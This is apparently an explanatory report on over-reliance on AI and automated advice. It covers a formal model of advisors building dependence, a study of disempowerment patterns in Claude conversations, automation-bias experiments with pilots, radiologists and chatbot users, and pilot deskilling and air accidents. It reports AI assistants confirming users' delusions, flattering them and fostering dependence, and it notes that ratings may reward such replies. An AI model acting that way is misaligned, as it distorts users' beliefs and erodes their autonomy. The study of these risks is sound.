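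A memory reset removes an advisor's reason to build dependence if sessions are short enough, as in the 15-round case. It doesn't limit how much influence the advisor can gain within a session. If each message could remove a tenth of the user's remaining independence, reliance could reach 77 percent by the fifteenth round. A reset may also do less in practice than in the model, because the user still remembers earlier sessions. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance restart above zero, which gives an advisor with a trusting user a lot of influence from the first message.

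Neither a cap nor a reset recovers what the person has already lost, such as the house that was sold. A cap also limits good advice along with bad, and a reset deletes context that made the advice useful. Someone has to keep the cap in place, and Oberman points out that the people who run institutions use AI advisors too.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature, chosen because it is simple enough to support proofs. In the equation, a person's ability to manage alone is fixed, so the model leaves out deskilling. For example, a driver who has forgotten the roads does worse on her own than she used to, even if a reset brings her reliance back to zero.

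Her goals are also fixed in the model, so the equations can't describe an advisor that gradually persuades her to want the easy task. She might not experience that change as a loss. Oberman leaves this case for later work.

People also use advice to make plans of their own. A driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone able to use advice this way can guarantee herself at least as much as the person in the model, so the model may overstate her loss. It is still unknown whether her guarantee also shrinks steadily as her reliance grows.

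Perhaps the model's least realistic simplification is that reliance depends on how engaging the messages are and not on how good the advice is. Most drivers would stop following directions that kept sending them the wrong way. Oberman simplifies on purpose, to obtain limits that hold however bad the advice is, but this means the model can't predict how much people will rely on an advisor.

### Signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations

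*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users. It studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) counts a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers can't determine someone's values from a chat transcript, so the paper mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. It also gives the rates of severe cases.

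| Kind of potential | A severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common. For each kind, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations showed mild potential. About 1 in 110 showed moderate action distortion, where a user regularly hands over significant decisions. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software.

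A small AI model first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one from none to severe. To test the grading, a person independently rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same grade as the person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.

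The agreement is decent, but the rates for severe cases are still uncertain. The researchers filled the test set with conversations that looked severe, so it can't show how often the model mistakes an ordinary conversation for a severe one. One such mistake in every 6,000 conversations could account for the whole figure for action distortion. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter wrongly discarded about 12 percent of the moderate and severe cases in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

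The people in these conversations mostly asked for what Claude gave them. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one, then came back for the next instruction. Others asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's answer. Users seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up control and Claude obliging. A few users later told Claude they regretted a message they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

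If Oberman's model is right, reliance should grow with use. The evidence from single conversations is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually escalated as a user built on each confirmation. Action distortion more often stayed level, with users returning for help at each new decision. Reliance could still have grown across conversations, but the researchers studied each one separately, so they couldn't tell.

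These rates also don't measure reliance itself. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, values that aren't the person's own, or actions that don't fit the person. The transcripts would also leave out much of what happened at the hospital. They would show somebody asking Claude to rank 35 requests and Claude doing so, but not whether any committee member read the ranking.

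### Do users reward it?

In Oberman's example, an advisor that builds dependence loses some approval at first. Ratings from Claude's users suggest that this loss may not occur. Users can mark a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations. About 80 percent of all the ratings were positive. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, the share was higher in conversations where that potential was moderate or severe.

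If messages that build dependence don't lower the advisor's immediate reward, Oberman's threshold falls to zero. An advisor whose objective puts any weight on the future would then benefit from sending them, and shortening sessions wouldn't remove that incentive unless they were cut to a single round. If users prefer these messages when they receive them, even an advisor trained only on immediate ratings would learn to send them.

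The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, though. Users choose which conversations to rate, and probably rate the ones that went especially well or badly. The researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a different reply. A conversation with disempowerment potential may also help the user a lot, and it won't necessarily make them more reliant next time.

Users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of regretting what they had done on Claude's advice. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about users who regretted sending a text message, but probably not about users who still believed a conspiracy theory that Claude had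 confirmed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common among its picks, so this particular model did little to encourage or prevent dependence.

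One of their examples also shows how hard it is to say which reply is better. An overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the AI to "just decide for me". The preference model scored a reply that ordered the user to eat, rest and then work for 45 minutes much higher than one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. Many people in that position would prefer to be told what to do, and it might do them no harm, but it would be more worrying if they asked for this every day.

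Companies may also reward advisors for how much people use them, not only for approval. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that AI companies have strong incentives to get people to spend more time, send more messages and return more often. People who depend on an advisor will probably do all three, even if they don't rate its replies any higher.

### The rise in 2025 and what caused it

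Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before. But the rise continued over several months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have appeared all at once.

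Conversations about relationships, health and other personal subjects also made up a growing share of those rated. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more trusting as they got used to Claude, or more willing to tell it about their troubles.

Or the change may have been in who gave ratings, and why. As AI models improve, fewer people complain about broken code or wrong answers, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. This explanation fits the rise in positive ratings from about 76 to 84 percent over the period, and the fall in the share of rated conversations about software. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed, but they don't try to estimate how much each one did.

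Researchers also found that personal subjects tended to be most popular in the months when conversations about them had the highest disempowerment potential. For mental health, the correlation was 0.92, but this rests on only about 14 months of data, and two things that both rise over the same year will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Any test of Oberman's model with these data has the same problem. Claude's replies may have made people more reliant, or people who were already inclined to defer may have asked for that kind of reply. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign advisors to people at random and follow those people for some time.

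*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic (flattering and quick to agree), neutral or challenging, while a comparison group had no AI. People generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect seemed to come from feeling understood by the AI, not from greater certainty.

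This effect is small, and it concerns whom people would ask rather than whose advice they follow, which is what Oberman's $\varepsilon$ describes. But it supports the assumption that the way an advisor talks can draw people toward it, even if its advice doesn't improve.

Another experiment could be adapted to measure how fast reliance fades. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The study didn't measure how often anyone followed AI advice, but researchers could estimate $\delta$ by repeating it and recording how often participants did so before and after the break.

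## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Relying on an advisor does little harm while its advice is good, so researchers who study over-reliance usually arrange for some of the advice to be wrong. They look for two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the system also failed to flag, and an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. The hospital committee would make an error of omission if the advisor left a failing generator off the list and no member asked about it. It would make an error of commission if it bought an unnecessary scanner because the advisor ranked the scanner first.

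### A false fire alarm in the cockpit

The study of automation bias began in aviation. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of aircraft with computerized displays on simulated routes where the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

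*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) also reports that some pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators of fire that they remembered seeing but that had never appeared. An airline that asked these pilots whether they had checked would have received sincere reassurances based on false memories.

The false-alarm test had no comparison group of pilots flying without the alert system. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment that did have one, though its participants were 80 students, not pilots. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events,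 the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also obeyed about 65 percent of its false instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Students without the aid received no false instructions, so they couldn't make that mistake. Those with the aid relied on it even though they underestimated it. On average they thought it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent.

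The aid still helped overall, as students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. A student who ignored the gauges and always followed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100, so the students' own monitoring and judgment added less than one correct response in 100.

In another experiment, Skitka found no detectable difference in either kind of error between 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. This fits the earlier argument that a committee may check less carefully than one administrator, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve. Mosier found that the professional pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and pilots who are already careful may feel more accountable.

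### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical studies have found similar effects. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

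A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table compares the two studies by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
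|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It seems to have protected the brain-scan readers completely, but that result rests on only 30 readings at each level of experience. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped readers. Sánchez adds that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

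An AI's errors of omission may be just as serious. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. The researchers had also deliberately included many AI errors in this study. But readers have nothing to disagree with when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, so this kind of mistake is probably harder to catch than a false finding.

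People may be no more gullible about machines than about human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or what they thought was a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary difficulty in judging advice under uncertainty.

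### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

An AI chatbot can explain its answers, which might help people catch its mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they chose. One group received the model's normal suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The training therefore did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

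Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people solving short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

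People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. People without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles, while those who had one solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

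Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking the problem through. They describe AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that it now influences decisions as much as the other two. Experiments with seven puzzles show that people often accept a chatbot's answer to a question they could have worked out, but they can't establish that AI influences decisions in general as much as intuition and deliberation do.

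The 80 percent figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many of them would have reached the same wrong answer alone. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those people answered without opening it. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles people answered without it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 of every 100 puzzles on which they consulted it.

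*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI by coincidence. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients while an AI produced diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (P = .09). Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from about 62 to 75 percent. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

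### When people reject good advice

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found the opposite tendency, which they named algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

Doctors may also underuse a good advisor. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians would probably have done much better by copying its answers. The trial didn't establish why they failed to benefit, but one suggestion is that they dismissed correct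 advice that contradicted their first impression.

The largest study in a working hospital also found no sign that doctors were copying from the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 2,069 patients at two medical centers in western China were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, or to see the specialist without it. The chatbot asked about symptoms and sent the doctor a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists read these reports for about 15 seconds on average. Consultations shortened from 4.4 minutes to 3.1 when patients used the chatbot on their own. Yet a statistical classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot.

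Tao and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. It is weaker evidence about how the doctors would treat bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the reports contradicted the doctors' notes in only about 3 to 6 percent of cases, although many notes were too incomplete to compare. If a chatbot usually reaches the same conclusion a doctor would, the notes will look the same whether the doctor copies it or thinks independently.

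### Why the results differ

One difference between the studies is whether people saw the advisor fail. Dietvorst's participants did, while the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for people without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which helped.

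Having evidence of one's own probably matters too. The Chinese specialists read a report for 15 seconds and then talked to the patient, which gave them new grounds for disagreement whether or not they sought them. Sánchez suggests that people use AI better when they can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a scan, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

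That explanation doesn't fit Skitka's students well, because accurate gauges were on the same screen as the false instructions. The students were probably concentrating on the joystick. Mosier likewise found that pilots under time pressure searched for information less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses. So how much time and attention people have for checking may matter as much as whether a check is available.

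The form of the advice may also have a large effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some with diagnoses from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists agreed with it 25 to 31 percent of the time if they saw a single diagnosis and 30 percent if they saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities chose the wrong diagnosis at the top 63 to 80 percent of the time. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so the list's errors may have been harder to spot. But the gap is large, and perhaps a list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

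The hospital committee is at a disadvantage on nearly all of these counts. It works from a ranked list, has little time, gathers no evidence of its own and may wait years to learn whether a purchase was a mistake.

### Why a better advisor's mistakes get through

An invented example shows how following advice can be sensible on average and still let most of the advisor's mistakes through. Suppose a person makes the right decision 80 percent of the time when working alone. With right advice she is correct 95 percent of the time, and with wrong advice 20 percent of the time. If the advisor is wrong in a share $r$ of cases, her accuracy with its help is

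$$0.95(1-r) + 0.20r = 0.95 - 0.75r$$

This is higher than 0.80 whenever $r$ is below 0.20. So she gains from an advisor that errs less than 20 percent of the time, even though she goes wrong in four out of five cases where it errs.

| Advisor's error rate | Her accuracy with advice | Her accuracy if she always obeyed | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Of these, she still decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
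| 30% | 72.5% | 70% | 300 | 60 |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 200 | 40 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 90% | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 91.3% | 95% | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 94.3% | 99% | 10 | 2 |

With these numbers, once the advisor is good enough to be worth consulting, she would make even fewer mistakes by always following it. She corrects a fifth of its errors but wrongly overrides a twentieth of its correct recommendations. If it errs 1 percent of the time, then in every 1,000 decisions she corrects 2 errors and introduces about 50. Average accuracy alone would therefore favor following the recommendations without thinking about them.

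The threshold depends on how good people are without help. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people working alone solved about 46 percent of the puzzles, and the same calculation gives a break-even error rate of about 64 percent. Participants with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, which is below that rate, solved slightly more of the puzzles, about 51 percent.

Average accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a mistake costs $k$ times as much in the cases where the advisor is wrong as it does elsewhere. Advice raises her accuracy by 15 points when it is right and lowers it by 60 points when it is wrong, so it pays only if

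$$0.15(1-r) > 0.60rk, \quad\text{or}\quad k < \frac{1-r}{4r}$$

If the advisor is wrong 5 percent of the time, it does more harm than good when those mistakes are more than about five times as damaging. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, they would have to be about 25 times as damaging. A hospital could reach that level if the advisor ranked beds and scanners a little better than the committee every year and then overlooked the failing generator.

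A very capable advisor's errors might do less damage than this, because people might get the same questions wrong without it. But the errors could do more damage if hundreds of hospitals use the same advisor, since all of them could receive the same wrong recommendation, whereas radiologists working alone tend to make different mistakes. The example also assumes that she always resists a fifth of the wrong advice, but a long record of good advice would probably make her less watchful.

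A more accurate advisor also gives her less practice at noticing errors, and less warning if it gets worse. At an error rate of 20 percent, she catches a wrong recommendation about once in 25 decisions, and at 1 percent about once in 500. A committee that decided 35 requests a year and caught the same share of errors would, at 1 percent, catch one about every 14 years. If the advisor's error rate then rose to 5 percent, the committee would still catch a mistake only about once every three years, and could easily take it for bad luck.

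## What did automation do to pilots' skills and authority?

Designers of automated factories and cockpits in the early 1980s often saw the human operator as the unreliable part of the system. They automated what they could, then left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves people with the hardest part of the job and removes the practice they need to do it.

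### The tasks nobody could automate

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while someone out of practice overcorrects and then struggles to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or just responding to the correction. Operators usually take over from the automation because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when lack of practice has reduced it.

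Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run the plants by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. A person taking over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects doesn't have that time.

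Watching the machine is no easier, because even a motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, she can't check them by working them out herself. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The hospital committee would be in this position if its advisor understood the 35 requests better than any member did.

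Bainbridge briefly considered computers that only give advice. People following advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Operators of the most successful automated systems rarely have to intervene, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

### Which flying skills lasted

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. In a 1971 experiment that suggested what to expect, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

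The 747 pilots showed the same pattern. When they flew an arrival with no autopilot and no flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to steer), they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They did much worse when they navigated by radio beacons without the flight computer.

| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
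| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. Lack of practice can't fully explain the contrast between the pilots' manual flying and their navigation, because they rarely practiced either. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with all the automation off, and none practiced navigating by beacon alone.

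Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's failure alerts and made some instruments give false readings. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 slowed the aircraft enough to set off the stall warning. Eight did so at least four times. Pilots who reported practicing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better than the others.

During the rest of the session, an experimenter asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their mental skills by actively following what the computer does. This is plausible, but it rests on correlations among 16 people, with no earlier scores to show how much skill each had lost. The copilot also had orders not to point out mistakes,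 although a real copilot would.

Larger studies found that handling skills also fade somewhat. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline fly a manual approach in a simulator. The long-haul pilots were less accurate than the short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, report that the same short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots two to four. The long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers.

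Haslbeck and colleagues caution that the two groups flew different types of Airbus, although the manufacturer designed them to handle alike. Both types are highly automated, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of making few landings. Automation further reduces pilots' practice by flying most of the hours between landings.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots with one engine out, a crosswind and no automatic help. An examiner rated 22 percent as tolerable but weak, though all of them had just passed their regular license check. Total flying hours didn't predict performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed, and the number of recent approaches accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences in steadiness. Ebbatson tested many such relationships,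 so some of the apparent links may be due to chance, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline license when they flew basic maneuvers without automation. Puentes, however, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, found no significant difference between voluntary incident reports from pilots of traditional and advanced cockpits. Voluntary reports cover only what pilots choose to disclose, so they are weaker evidence than a simulator test.

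McKenney observes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that pilots now regard skills once considered "typical" as "basic or reversionary", meaning skills to fall back on. A pilot can therefore fully meet current standards and still lack skills that earlier pilots used every day.

### Air France 447

On the night of May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. This account comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, near storms over the Atlantic.

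A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots learn early in training to recover by lowering the nose.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed sensors. The copilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
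| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The nose keeps rising, to 11 degrees. |
| 2:10:25 to 2:10:47 | The second copilot notices that they are climbing and repeatedly asks for a descent. His colleague lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The copilot at the controls applies full thrust and raises the nose. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet. |
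| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:12:15 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| About 2:13:45 | Both pilots move their control sticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The speed readings on the left side were wrong for only 29 seconds at first. If the copilots had kept the aircraft's attitude and thrust roughly steady, they would probably have had time to sort out the problem. Instead, the aircraft left its safe range of flight in less than a minute, and none of the three pilots ever said that it had stalled.

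Weak flying skill explains a good deal of this, but most of the skills the copilots lacked were ones they had never had the chance to build. BEA found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. They had practiced stalls in simulators at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew when to expect the warning. Ordinary flights didn't give them the missing practice, because autopilots normally fly the cruise. Bainbridge had worried about a later generation of operators who would never build such skills.

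The copilots had also made few recent landings. In the previous 30 days, one had landed once and the other twice, much like the long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles*. But skill at landing wouldn't necessarily have helped them recognize a stall at 38,000 feet.

The cockpit made the problem harder to diagnose. It displayed no message that the speed measurements disagreed. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. The stall warning also depended on the measured speed and cut out below 60 knots, so it stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and came back when the copilot responded correctly.

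The flight director may have misled him as well. Its guidance bars vanished when the speed readings failed, then reappeared and at times indicated that he should raise the nose. BEA thinks he may have trusted them because they had come back, which would make this a case of automation bias outside the laboratory. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director, but the crew never started that procedure.

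The BEA found earlier incidents in which crews had also doubted stall warnings, so it treated the reaction as one that could recur. Casner and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging. Almost all of their pilots set off the stall warning, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when they first felt it. But the pilots were in a simulator and probably expected trouble.

### A computer that can refuse a command

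The copilot may also have believed that an Airbus couldn't stall. In normal conditions, this is nearly true. The pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces and keep the wing from exceeding a safe angle even if the pilot pulls all the way back. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection. It goes further than advice because the computer can override part of the pilot's command.

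The case for this limit is strongest in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull back fully and climb almost as steeply as the wings allow, without having to find the limit by feel. The same limit could prevent a pilot from doing something drastic that the situation required, but in most airline flying that seems much rarer than an accidental stall.

Regulators agreed to this transfer in writing. Certification rules normally require an aircraft to resist slowing down, so that the pilot has to pull harder on the stick as the plane approaches a stall. The A330 lacks this resistance once its protections are lost. BEA explains that the authorities accepted this under special conditions because the protections would guard against a stall.

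The transfer also has defined limits. The protections need reliable airspeed data, and when the computers on Air France 447 rejected all three sources, they switched to a mode without stall protection. The switch was sensible because a computer acting on false speeds could be dangerous. But it returned full responsibility to the pilots when they had the least information, in an aircraft that could now stall without the usual warning through the stick. The second copilot called out the change of mode, but his colleague may not have understood what it meant.

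### When the machine outranks the controller

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system (TCAS or ACAS), which detects nearby aircraft and can instruct the crew to climb or descend. If two aircraft with the system are on a collision course, their units coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions. The pilots fly the maneuver themselves, so the system is formally an advisor, but it works well only if both crews follow it.

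On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system called for a climb, while the Boeing's called for a descent. The cockpit recording shows that the Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. One man pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and another that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, and so did the Boeing. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

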